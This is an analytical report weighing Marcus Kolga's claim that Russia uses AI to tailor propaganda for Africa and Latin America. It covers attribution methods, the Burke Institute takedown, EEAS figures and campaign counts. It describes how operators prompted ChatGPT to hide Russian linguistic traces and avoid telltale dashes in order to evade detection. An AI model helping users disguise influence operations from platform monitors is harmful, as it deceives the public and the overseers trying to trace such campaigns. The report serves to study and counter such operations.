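# Marcus Kolga's November 2026 warning about Russia's use of AI for propaganda in Africa and Latin America

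## What Kolga said, and what the claim rests on

Governments have long run influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion and politics in other countries. Russia does some of this work openly, by funding RT and Sputnik, its best-known state media. In covert operations, the people responsible hide who they are, often by posing as a local news site or an independent institute. Everything they spread is propaganda, whether it is true, slanted or false, and disinformation is the part that is false or misleading and spread on purpose. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the operators have also had cheap access to language models, AI systems that write, edit and translate text on request.

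In November 2026 Marcus Kolga, a Canadian disinformation researcher, told Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, that Russia was increasingly using AI to tailor its propaganda to different audiences, with particular attention to Africa and Latin America. Kolga offered no evidence about either region, though the idea seems plausible because language models translate cheaply and people in the two regions speak many languages. His remark also combines several claims that need different kinds of proof.

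### The interview and its wording

The remark comes from an interview in Ukrainian, *Маркус Колга, експерт із протидії дезінформації* ("Marcus Kolga, expert in countering disinformation"), which Ukrinform published on 24 November 2026. All English translations from the Ukrainian here are unofficial. Most of the interview is about Canada. According to the headline, Russian propaganda there aims mainly to weaken support for Ukraine, and the introduction begins with the exposure, two years earlier, of a Canadian outlet that had spread Russian narratives to an audience of millions.

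Kolga mentioned Africa and Latin America in his answer to the second question. The interviewer suggested that Russian propaganda had grown much stronger after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and asked how Moscow's strategy had changed. Kolga partly agreed. The operations became even more active in 2022, he said, but he thought one of the sharpest escalations came in 2014, after Russia occupied Crimea. He said Russia had tried to justify the invasion by claiming that Nazis ran Ukraine, and compared this with the Cold War, when Moscow also called its critics Nazis. The means of spreading these old messages had changed a good deal in recent years.

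Kolga's next two sentences were about AI. In the first, he said Russia was "ever more actively" using AI and other technologies "to adapt propaganda to different audiences". In the second, he said Russia paid "particular attention" to the Global South, a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia. He singled out Africa and Latin America, where he said AI "helps overcome language barriers and expand its information presence".

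Kolga may well have answered in English, in which case the Ukrainian is a translation and no single word should be given much weight. Even so, his statements are less specific than they first appear. He mentions no region when he describes adapting propaganda to audiences. When he discusses Africa and Latin America, he mentions languages and presence, and readers have to infer from the previous sentence that propaganda is adapted there too. It is also unclear whether those regions get "particular attention" in Russian propaganda as a whole or only in the part that uses AI. "Presence" refers to how much material Russia puts out, or in how many places, so an operation can have a large presence and very few readers.

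On 25 November Ukrinform published the remark as a separate story, *ШІ допомагає Росії розширювати географію дезінформаційних кампаній* (2026). The headline, which had already served as a subheading in the interview, means "AI helps Russia expand the geography of disinformation campaigns". This is stronger than the quotation beneath it, in which Kolga spoke of propaganda and a larger presence in two regions. The headline refers to disinformation and suggests that AI has carried Russian campaigns into countries they did not reach before. The story also kept the rise in 2022 but dropped what Kolga had said about 2014, so the invasion looks more like the starting point than it did in his answer.

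InternetUA reprinted the story as *ШІ допомагає Росії розширювати географію дезінформаційних кампаній* (2026) shortly after midnight on 26 November. The examples in the reprint are from Canada rather than Africa or Latin America: resentment of government spending, the movement for the province of Alberta to leave Canada, and a meme of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, throwing money at President Zelensky while wildfires burn behind them.

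### What Kolga offers as evidence

Kolga cites no figures, cases or documents for Africa and Latin America, so readers cannot check his remark by following up its sources. This is normal in an interview, where a specialist may sum up years of reading in a sentence, and it does not make the remark wrong.

When discussing Canada, by contrast, Kolga bases his account of Russian aims on papers from Russia's presidential administration that became public through FBI court filings on the Doppelganger operation, according to Ukrinform's *Експерт* (2026), another story from the same conversation. Those papers concern Western countries. He also compares how well different messages work in Canada. In Ukrinform's *Російська propаганда в Канаді поширює наративи про «нацистську Україну» та корупцію* (2026), he says the most persistent falsehood there is that Ukraine is a Nazi state, but that most Canadians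 recognise it as disinformation and it appeals mainly to the far right and far left. He thinks the claim that Ukraine is hopelessly corrupt and Canadian aid is wasted has more political influence.

Kolga argues in Ukrinform's *Росія використовує меми для поширення дезінформації в Канаді* (2026) that such operations work because Russia is very good at finding existing problems and quarrels and tying those real grievances to false stories about Ukraine. His example is the Carney meme, which turned a severe fire season into a complaint about aid. If he is right, this complicates the remark about AI, because somebody has to know which grievance to pick, and translating Russian into Spanish or Hausa does not supply that knowledge.

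### Kolga's background and Ukrinform's position

Kolga is a Canadian of Estonian descent. He told Ukrinform that he grew up well aware of the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states and Ukraine, and that his interest in Russian disinformation developed while he worked in journalism and human rights. He mentions the "Bronze Night" of 2007, the riots in Tallinn over the removal of a Soviet war memorial, as a moment when Russia tried to destabilise Estonia. He then tracked Russian information campaigns systematically, especially those that distort history, and in 2020 he founded DisinfoWatch, a Canadian platform that analyses and documents foreign influence operations. He is also a senior fellow at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank in Ottawa. The interviewer says Russia and China have sanctioned him over his work.

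Kolga's experience is solid, but it centres on other regions. He describes DisinfoWatch as concerned with operations aimed at Canadians, and the formative episodes he recounts are from the Baltic and Ukraine. He is well placed to say how Moscow builds a narrative and how the same story returns from one decade to the next. Local journalists, platform investigators and AI companies have more direct evidence of what a covert news site in Burkina Faso publishes, or how good its machine translation is. His view of the two regions deserves attention as the informed judgement of a specialist in a neighbouring field. The sanctions show that two governments object to his work, but they have no bearing on whether this remark is accurate.

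Ukrinform belongs to the Ukrainian state, which is at war with Russia and gains when foreign readers see Russian propaganda as large, modern and dangerous. The agency does not appear to have misquoted Kolga, since its story repeats the two sentences exactly as they appear in the interview. Ukraine's interest shows in the headline and in the introduction to the interview, where Ukrinform itself asserts that AI lets propagandists adapt messages faster and spread them on a much larger scale.

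### Similar statements from intelligence services

Many official sources make claims similar to Kolga's. The one closest to his in geographical scope is a review by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which Ukrinform's *Russia running large-scale disinfo ops in Africa, Latin America* summarises. The service describes a journalism course in Bamako, the capital of Mali, that offered the prospect of a job afterwards. The organisers presented it as the work of an independent news agency, the African Initiative, but the service says Russian intelligence supervises the project. The service also counts more than 30 African television channels that carry Russian content, and cites contracts with Kenyan media groups that give access to millions of listeners and readers in several countries. In Latin America, it says, RT and Sputnik share offices, camera operators and equipment with Venezuela's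 Telesur and Iran's HispanTV.

The offices, contracts, training and borrowed airtime in that account are enough to explain a growing Russian presence in both regions, and none of them requires AI. Evidence that Russia is doing more in Africa therefore doesn't yet show that AI is helping it.

The same service separately reported signs that Russia had used OpenAI's models to produce fake news and had targeted specific audiences on social media, according to Ukrinform's *Russia exploits AI in circulating propaganda*. The Center for Countering Disinformation, another Ukrainian state body, has made a similar point about video, this time with a count from a named company. In Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, the center cites researchers at Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company, who identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos in a modular campaign with different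 themes for different audiences, including military personnel.

Five days before the interview, Ukraine's military intelligence agency called generative AI "one of the key tools" with which Russian services try to split societies in the European Union. Ukrinform's *ГУР* (the agency's Ukrainian acronym) carried the statement on 19 November. The examples in InternetUA's *ГУР* (2026) are all European. Operators put the logos of respected media on AI-generated videos in which invented speakers recite claims that suit the Kremlin. They also make up quotations from politicians, accuse them of crimes, and circulate calls to split Germany in two again. Ukrinform mentioned the statement at the end of its story on Kolga, as though a claim about Europe and one about Africa and Latin America supported each other.

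The most senior official is Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, who addressed the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. She said to expect more "cognitive warfare" as Russia "dramatically increases its misinformation budget" and as AI allows personalised manipulation on a larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), a Reuters report. The report gives no figure for the budget. She was talking about Russian escalation in Europe, and her example was a "completely fake" story about a call between the British prime minister and the French president. She mentioned Africa and Latin America in a different context, counting people whom Russia coerced from those continents among the dead and wounded at the front (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). Russia has repeatedly denied accusations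 of hybrid warfare, according to The Straits Times.

These statements should not be counted as separate confirmations, because three of the four bodies belong to the Ukrainian state and the fourth to one of its main supporters. Intelligence services may well hold evidence that they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot weigh it. Kolga's remark links AI to Africa and Latin America, but the detailed statement about those regions does not mention AI, and the two from late 2026 that stress AI are about Europe.

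### The claims to check

Taken apart, the remark and the answer around it yield five claims that evidence could support or undermine.

- **Growth since 2022.** Kolga said that Russian operations became more active in 2022, on top of an earlier surge in 2014. He was speaking of operations in general, and he did not put the increase down to AI. The timing makes the two easy to confuse, because the full-scale invasion began in February 2022 and ChatGPT appeared that November. A rise after that year could come from the war, from the new tools or from investigators looking harder.
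- **Use of AI in Africa.** This needs actual operations, with good grounds for calling them Russian and good grounds for saying that AI produced some of the material.
- **Use of AI in Latin America.** The standard of proof is the same, but a case from one region cannot stand in for the other. The operators may differ, and so may the local media through which they work.
- **Translation.** Kolga said that AI helps Russia over language barriers. Spanish and Portuguese reach most of Latin America, and language models handle both well. Africa is much harder. French, English, Arabic and Portuguese go a long way there, but many people mainly use low-resource languages, which have little digital text for AI to learn from. Bambara, widely spoken in Mali, is one.
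- **Tailoring.** To tailor a message is to change its content to suit one audience's concerns. An article about NATO that an operator puts into flawless Swahili is still the same article. A version that links NATO to a local dispute over land or fuel prices would count as tailored, and to credit AI with it, investigators would have to show that the model helped to choose or shape the link, since a person could have done that part.

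Kolga also left open whether the propaganda works in these regions. He said which stories persuade people in Canada and which do not, but for Africa and Latin America he claimed only "presence". Presence does not establish influence, because a network can publish thousands of articles a month in good French that hardly anyone in Dakar or Abidjan opens.

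## How investigators tell that an operation is Russian and uses AI

Testing Kolga's remark against a real operation requires knowing who ran it, whether they used AI, and what they used it for. Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation and with what confidence, so it answers only the first question. News coverage tends to blur the three questions and treat good evidence on one as evidence on another.

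Operators from several countries use AI, so its use alone does not show that an operation is Russian. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes covert networks that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram, mostly in the first half of 2026. The operators who used AI included Iranians, an influence-for-hire business in Israel, and a Ukrainian in Bulgaria whose sites argued for supporting Ukraine's army. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that published more than 100 AI-written articles in under a month, and that Israel pays for it.

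A Russian operation can also be in the news for its connection to AI even if AI wrote none of its material. The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian Disinformation 'Infects' AI Chatbots, Researchers Warn* reported that all ten chatbots tested by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, repeated the network's false claims. This finding concerns what chatbots absorb, so it doesn't show whether AI wrote or translated any of the articles.

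### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence of AI use is an AI company's own record of an account. Its staff can read the prompts, see what language the operators wrote in, and match the output to posts that later appeared in public. These records usually establish what the model produced and often why. They are weaker evidence of who was using the account, because a VPN hides a user's location, and a company that is confident the user was in Russia may not know who paid them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places translating a text or building a website in a "gray zone", since ordinary customers ask for the same things, and the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single prompts. Kolga was referring to translation, so this ambiguity applies to his remark.

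Leaked internal documents and invoices can show who ran an operation better than company records can, since they may name managers, clients and budgets. Kolga based his account of Canada on leaked Russian presidential papers. But someone may have forged the documents or leaked only some of them, contractors exaggerate their results to clients, and a plan doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. An invoice for an AI subscription, such as those from the Central African Republic, shows that someone bought access but not what they made with it.

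Investigators also look at technical traces, such as who registered a website, where it sends visitors, and which other sites share its servers. Meta links ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign known for imitation news sites, partly because both gave work to the same contractor and redirected web links in similar ways. Such evidence can connect one website to another and sometimes to a company. But two separate operations may hire the same contractor, and the way an article is hosted doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

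Any reader can check a text or video for visible slips. A clumsy phrase may give away the writer's first language, and a leftover instruction to a chatbot would show that somebody used one. Operators try to avoid such slips. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that in an OpenAI case involving an operation aimed at Africa, users asked ChatGPT to write like a "real, living journalist" and to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. The absence of slips is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Video is still easier to judge, and Meta could use forensic analysis to identify most of the AI-generated clips it reviewed.

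Automatic AI-text detectors provide even weaker evidence. They use patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a passage, but they sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, especially in short posts or texts that someone has edited or translated. A high score also doesn't show which model wrote the text, who used it or why. Detectors are more useful on large collections of text. If thousands of articles on one site score far above those of comparable newspapers, the difference is evidence of AI use, even though any single score might be wrong.

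Government statements without supporting evidence rank lowest, but some governments publish their evidence. VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, analyzed 77 documented operations for its report on the Russian network Storm-1516. The report describes the operations' content, the chain by which they spread and the foreign actors involved.

### The International Burke Institute

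On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts for promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives enough detail to distinguish the operators from the tools they used.

OpenAI says the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, and used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Meta then followed up information from OpenAI and linked the institute's Facebook and Instagram accounts to people in Russia. The two findings are only partly independent, because Meta started with OpenAI's lead but had its own data to examine.

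Neither company names a Russian agency or firm. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. There is good evidence that people in Russia covertly promoted the institute, but more evidence would be needed to support the claim that the Russian state set it up.

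The institute denies the accusation and says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and credits its sources in full, according to The Jerusalem Post. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, was unconvinced. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she writes that no named person signed the statement and that it did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute. She adds that the institute's roster included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never heard of the institute.

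**Whether it used AI.** It did. OpenAI had the accounts' activity and found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

The operation used ChatGPT mostly to write short posts advertising the institute's articles. It also used ChatGPT to reply to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and kept asking for summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing.

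The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. The company checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, belonged to the Migration Policy Institute but appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Other texts look as though a Slavic speaker drafted them and a machine translated them. An article on Germany calls the country's "traffic light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Other Slavic languages have the same word, so the slip suggests that the original was in a Slavic language, but not necessarily that it came from Russia. Ordinary translation software could have produced the slip.

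OpenAI found the institute's "sovereignty" index more notable than anything ChatGPT wrote. The index claimed to measure how independent each country really is, but the operators used it to praise Russia and to argue that other states were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU. One report, though, gave President Trump the world's top score when he arrived in Beijing, then accused him of giving up some of that autonomy before he left. OpenAI says its models did not write these country reports either.

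The operators probably also used AI tools other than ChatGPT. Meta found invented analysts, journalists and former officials on Instagram, with AI-generated portraits and videos of them speaking to the camera. OpenAI does not list these images or videos among ChatGPT's output. Meta also mentions AI-generated material used to support the personas, possibly including research articles, and another company's model may have written some of those.

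The introduction to Brandt's article, which appeared in a specialist publication, wrongly says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers, an index". OpenAI says this did not happen. The evidence that the operators used ChatGPT is sound, but the introduction turns it into a claim about what ChatGPT made. Further down, Brandt more accurately describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute.

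Few people seem to have noticed the posts, which typically drew few views. Meta counted about 200 followers for the Facebook pages and about 200 for the Instagram accounts, although the network had spent around $6,400 on advertising. The Telegram channels had more, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though follower counts can include fake accounts. The targets were Western, especially French, so the case is useful for its method but provides no evidence about Africa or Latin America.

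### What the companies cannot see

OpenAI could describe the Burke operation because the operators used ChatGPT. If they had used a competitor's model, only the competitor would have had the prompts. Companies can partly make up for this by publishing their findings. OpenAI says it used Anthropic's report on an operation exposed in 2025 to connect that operation with one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. But operators increasingly combine several models. In 2025, a probably Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators, so OpenAI had the prompts but not the videos.

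Open-weight models leave a bigger gap, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, and its maker then has no account to ban and no prompts to read. Investigators have only leaks, technical traces and the text itself to work from. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, concludes that Russia-linked operators use AI tools available on the open market and cannot devote significant resources to building their own. These tools include both subscriptions and free downloads, and an operation that used only downloads would never appear in a company report.

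Writers can easily misreport which model an operation used. In *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) writes that OpenAI's October 2025 report found Russian-linked actors running influence campaigns with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. But OpenAI's summary of that report mentions DeepSeek when describing Chinese-language accounts that worked on phishing and malware and asked ChatGPT about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. The summary describes the probably Russian operation with the video prompts just before those accounts, and the two cases seem to have been confused in the retelling.

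The published cases are also a selection, because a company has to notice the accounts, investigate them and decide to publish. Careless operators are probably overrepresented. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total includes scammers and hackers, and it doesn't show how many influence operations went unnoticed. The companies also have an interest in reporting that they caught the culprits and that AI made little difference, because this reflects well on them. Outsiders can check the public posts and the copied articles but not the prompts. A published case is therefore good evidence that operators use AI in a certain way, but not of how common that is. A region may be missing from the reports because nobody was looking there.

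### How many operations use AI

The best-known figures come from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), which recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It found AI in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 incidents the year before. An incident is a deceptive action by one or more actors, and a single campaign can include several related incidents. The EEAS included an incident in the AI total if the operators used AI to produce or distribute content, so one cloned voice and a website of generated articles could each count as one incident.

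The EEAS warns that its sample is selective and does not cover every region or language. X accounted for 88% of the content it recorded, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most platforms. The fifteen countries it found targeted most often include only one in Africa, Côte d'Ivoire, and none in Latin America. Some of the rise since 2024 may also reflect investigators getting better at recognising AI. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, calls the increase exponential in her foreword, but two annual totals are not enough to show that.

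Not all of the 147 incidents are Russian, either. The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed but noted signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) makes a larger error with the same data. It says that all 540 incidents involved AI, which is more than three times the true figure.

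Meta reported an even higher count, finding some form of generative AI in every covert influence network covered in its August 2026 report. This is compatible with the EEAS's figure because Meta counted whole networks, which may run for months and have many chances to use AI, and a single generated profile photo was enough for a network to count. One of these networks targeted France and several African countries, including Mali and Burkina Faso. Meta thinks freelancers ran it for Russian individuals. Meta describes the network's fake profiles, advertising and pages made to look local, but doesn't specify what the AI was used for.

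### The Breakout Scale

Many investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare how far influence operations spread. Ben Nimmo, who researches such operations, proposed it in a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington (Nimmo 2020, *The Breakout Scale*). He argued that outsiders can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, but they can observe whether its content spread beyond the place where the operators planted it. Each such jump to a new audience is a "breakout". Several of Nimmo's examples involve the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the "troll factory" in St Petersburg.

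| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform, within the community where it started. | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within a couple of hours. |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading. | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network, posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted. |
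| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media. | The conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon, before the press covered them. |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce it. | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two IRA accounts in an article in January 2017. |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it. | The musician Roger Waters falsely called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, "fake". |
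| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence. | Russian hackers leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and senior party officials resigned. |

OpenAI put the Burke operation at the lower end of Category Three because it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people.

An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. The IRA reached Category Six in 2016 but had fallen well below it two years later. Hostile coverage also counts as a breakout, because it can introduce the content to new readers.

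The scale measures an operation's potential impact, not how many people follow or respond to it. An operation with a large following on one platform can stay in Category Two, while a call for violence that hardly anyone answers is rated Category Six. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people turned up for that side and about 60 for the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still rates it a Six because anyone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

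*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic calling for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and work their way into communities. A fake persona that spends months winning the trust of a few local journalists could do real damage and still get a low rating.

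## Whether Russian operations have grown since 2022

Russian state media have clearly expanded in Africa since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Covert operations there have probably grown too, although the best-known figures measure the increase less well than they seem to. Comparable figures for Latin America are much harder to find. Part of the rise came before ChatGPT, so that part must have had other causes.

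### Before the invasion

Russia was courting audiences in the Global South long before 2022. RT launched an Arabic channel in 2007 and a Spanish one in 2009. The Washington Institute (2018), an American think tank, reported that Moscow was already giving priority to the developing world, mainly to Spanish and Arabic speakers. The "particular attention" Kolga describes is therefore at least partly an old policy.

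State media also had local partners. *The digital Middle East* (Janadze, 2022) describes how Russia built up its Arabic media after it intervened in Syria in 2015. In 2016 Sputnik and Sham FM, a popular Syrian radio station, started a daily one-hour programme on the war that singled out Russian actions for praise. Russia later made similar arrangements with broadcasters in Africa.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who led the Wagner mercenary group until his death in 2023, ran most of Russia's covert operations of this kind in Africa. From 2018, organisations linked to him ran Facebook pages aimed at seven countries, including Madagascar, Mozambique and the Central African Republic. The pages praised ruling-party candidates, stirred up anger at France and promoted Russian interests in mining and arms. They posted 48,000 times and drew more than 9.7 million interactions, according to the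 Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Documented Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2022). The operators ran some accounts from abroad but also paid local people to post, so they had native speakers without using AI.

Facebook removed that network in October 2019. In December 2020 it removed rival Russian and French networks that had been trying to sway opinion in the Central African Republic. The activity continued after these takedowns. In Sudan, a network linked to Prigozhin and the Internet Research Agency gained more than 440,000 followers with pages that posed as politicians or news organisations, and hired Sudanese citizens to run some of the pages.

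Automation was also common, and posting the same text to several pages at once did not require a language model. Before Mali's 2020 coup, a group of pro-Russian Facebook pages published a third of their posts within 60 seconds of one another.

### The EU ban and the first weeks of the war

The European Union banned RT and Sputnik in early March 2022, days after the invasion. This cut them off from many European viewers and gave them a reason to look for audiences elsewhere. Africa also mattered more to Moscow diplomatically. When the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion that month, 35 countries abstained, 17 of them African. In *Russian information operations outside of the Western information environment*, a 2024 report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Morley-Davies, Thomas and Baines argue that the Kremlin set out to exploit this split between Western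 countries and the rest.

But the ban can't fully explain RT's expansion in Africa. RT had registered at least four African domain names before the invasion, and by April 2022 the Africa Center was reporting that RT planned an editorial office in Nairobi. The ban may have sped up plans RT already had.

Covert pro-Russian activity rose immediately after the invasion of Ukraine. On 2 March 2022, thousands of new, fake and hacked Twitter accounts began pushing two hashtags in support of Putin and Russia, with South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria among the targets. In Nigeria, hackers broke into a tool for scheduling social media posts and sent 766 pro-Russian messages from 618 accounts, some of which belonged to journalists. The Africa Center lists the sponsor of both campaigns as undetermined, so they are stronger evidence of a burst of pro-Russian activity than of what the Russian state did.

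The most quoted figures for state media in this period are that RT Arabic and Sputnik Arabic increased their posting by about 35% and 80% respectively. Writers often credit these figures to the NATO centre, but Morley-Davies and colleagues, who wrote the centre's report, took them from Janadze's article of 19 April 2022. Janadze was describing Twitter over "the past few weeks". Morley-Davies and colleagues applied the figures to "social media platforms" and to the whole period since the invasion, which makes a short surge on one platform look like a lasting change.

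The surge is also hard to interpret. Janadze gives long-run averages of 180 tweets a day for RT Arabic and 87 for Sputnik Arabic. If the percentages are relative to those averages, each outlet was posting about 60 to 70 more tweets a day, but Janadze doesn't state the comparison period or whether Al Jazeera and BBC Arabic also posted more. Any news outlet would post more in the first weeks of a major war, so some of the increase may have been ordinary news coverage.

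Morley-Davies and colleagues also say that RT Arabic gained 10 million users after the invasion. They cite Janadze for this too, but the number does not appear in the text of Janadze's article. The 41% growth they report in Russian embassies' social media following between February 2022 and March 2023 comes from the Bulgarian site Factcheck.bg. That figure counts followers of Russian embassies in general, so it can't show how much more propaganda Russia aimed at Africa or Latin America.

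### New offices, partners and training

The evidence for growth is firmer for later years. In July 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that RT was broadcasting in more than 40 African countries in six languages (Kyiv Independent, *Russia scales up propaganda operations across Africa, Ukrainian intelligence says*, 2025). The agency said that RT had started producing material in Portuguese for Mozambique and Angola in June, and planned to broadcast in Amharic, for Ethiopia, by the end of the year.

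The figure of 40 countries doesn't show growth, because the agency gave no earlier figure for comparison. A more useful figure from the same statement is the number of RT's African partner channels, which doubled from 30 to 60 in two years. That period starts in about mid-2023, so the increase shows continued expansion well into the war but not what happened in 2022. The figure also counts a channel that carries one short programme a week the same as one that carries hours of RT every day.

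The agency added that RT had trained more than 1,000 media workers in 2024 and had begun full-time courses in Addis Ababa in June 2025. TASS, the Russian state news agency, was planning bureaus in Ethiopia, Senegal, Algeria, Congo and elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily check the agency's claim that Russia's security service, the FSB, controls hiring for the bureaus. The partnerships and new language services are easier to verify because people in those countries can see the broadcasts on television.

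Russia's own announcements also suggest growth. Sputnik opened editorial centres in Dar es Salaam and Johannesburg on 20 October 2026, with a video address from the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and a welcome from South Africa's deputy president, Paul Mashatile (Sputnik, 2026). Eight days later Dmitry Kiselev, who heads Sputnik's parent company, said the company intended to open a newsroom in Burkina Faso, its fourth in Africa, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *TGĐ Rossiya Segodnya Kiselev* (2026). RT also organised a Russia–Africa media forum in Moscow for 26–29 October, with Sputnik and TASS taking part. RT (2026) listed African politicians, heads of media companies and bloggers with millions of followers among the guests.

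Sputnik is unlikely to have invented an office that a deputy president publicly welcomed. But it wants to look successful, and an opening ceremony is little evidence of how many journalists will work there. The announcements and the Ukrainian statement come from opposite sides of the war, and both describe a growing Russian media presence in Africa.

There is much less evidence for comparing Russian operations in Latin America before and after 2022. RT had been broadcasting in Spanish for more than a decade when the war began. Ukrainian intelligence says RT shares offices with other broadcasters there, but this doesn't show how much changed after 2022. Morley-Davies and colleagues studied Egypt, Mali, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but no Latin American country.

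### The count of 189 campaigns

Articles about Russian disinformation in Africa often say that investigators have found 189 campaigns, 80 of them Russian. Both numbers come from *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa*, published on 13 March 2024 by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an academic institution within the US Defense Department. The centre had published a smaller count in *Mapping Disinformation in Africa* on 26 April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

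| | April 2022 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All documented campaigns | More than 50 | 189 |
| Campaigns linked to Russia | At least 16 | 80 |
| Countries targeted three or more times | 7 | 20 |
| Share from abroad | Roughly 60% "externally driven" | Nearly 60% "foreign state-sponsored" |

The centre's count of Russian campaigns rose fivefold in less than two years, but both figures are running totals, so an old campaign discovered in 2023 would raise the count as much as a new one. The 2024 figure includes campaigns in the Central African Republic and the Sahel that go back to 2018, and the centre doesn't say how many of the 80 began after its first count.

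More people were also looking for campaigns. The 2024 count drew on more than 30 African research, media and fact-checking organisations, according to the description of a podcast episode, *Disinformation campaigns on the African continent*. *Information Operations* (Roday and Daly, 2021) had described Russia's use of information in Africa as understudied and overlooked. A single research group could make a large difference to the early totals. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had identified nine of the campaigns on the centre's 2022 list, according to the lab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023).

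The centre acknowledged in 2022 that its figures were imprecise, and in 2024 that the total was "surely an undercount". An undercount distorts measured growth if the share of campaigns missed changes over time. If investigators found one in five Russian campaigns before 2022 and two in five afterwards, the published total would rise quickly even with Russia launching campaigns at the same rate as before.

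#### What counts as one campaign

The centre probably reached its 2022 count of "more than 50" campaigns, "at least 16" of them Russian, by counting each target country separately, although it doesn't explain its method. The list behind the count has only 23 rows. Six name Russian actors among the sponsors, and another three describe pro-Russian campaigns whose organisers are unknown or disguised. Counting each target country named in a row as a separate campaign gives 57 campaigns in total, including 16 from the six rows with Russian sponsors.

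DFRLab reported that the centre had found 23 campaigns, 16 of them linked to Russia. It appears to have mixed two units, since 23 matches the number of rows and 16 matches the number of countries.

By 2024 the centre had a separate category for 23 campaigns aimed at several parts of the continent, 16 of them Russian. If it counted each of these once, it was not using the unit that fits the 2022 list. It also changed its wording for foreign involvement. The 2022 list included private firms from Israel, Tunisia and elsewhere that worked for political clients, and it isn't clear that all of them would qualify as "state-sponsored".

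Even with a consistent definition, the number of campaigns doesn't measure the size of Russian operations. The 2022 list counts the seven-country Prigozhin network, with its 48,000 posts, as one campaign. It also counts as one campaign a Prigozhin-linked plan to discredit opposition parties before South Africa's 2019 election, though the centre lists the plan's impact as "uncertain". The count could fall while Russia publishes far more, or rise because Russia splits one operation into ten without publishing more.

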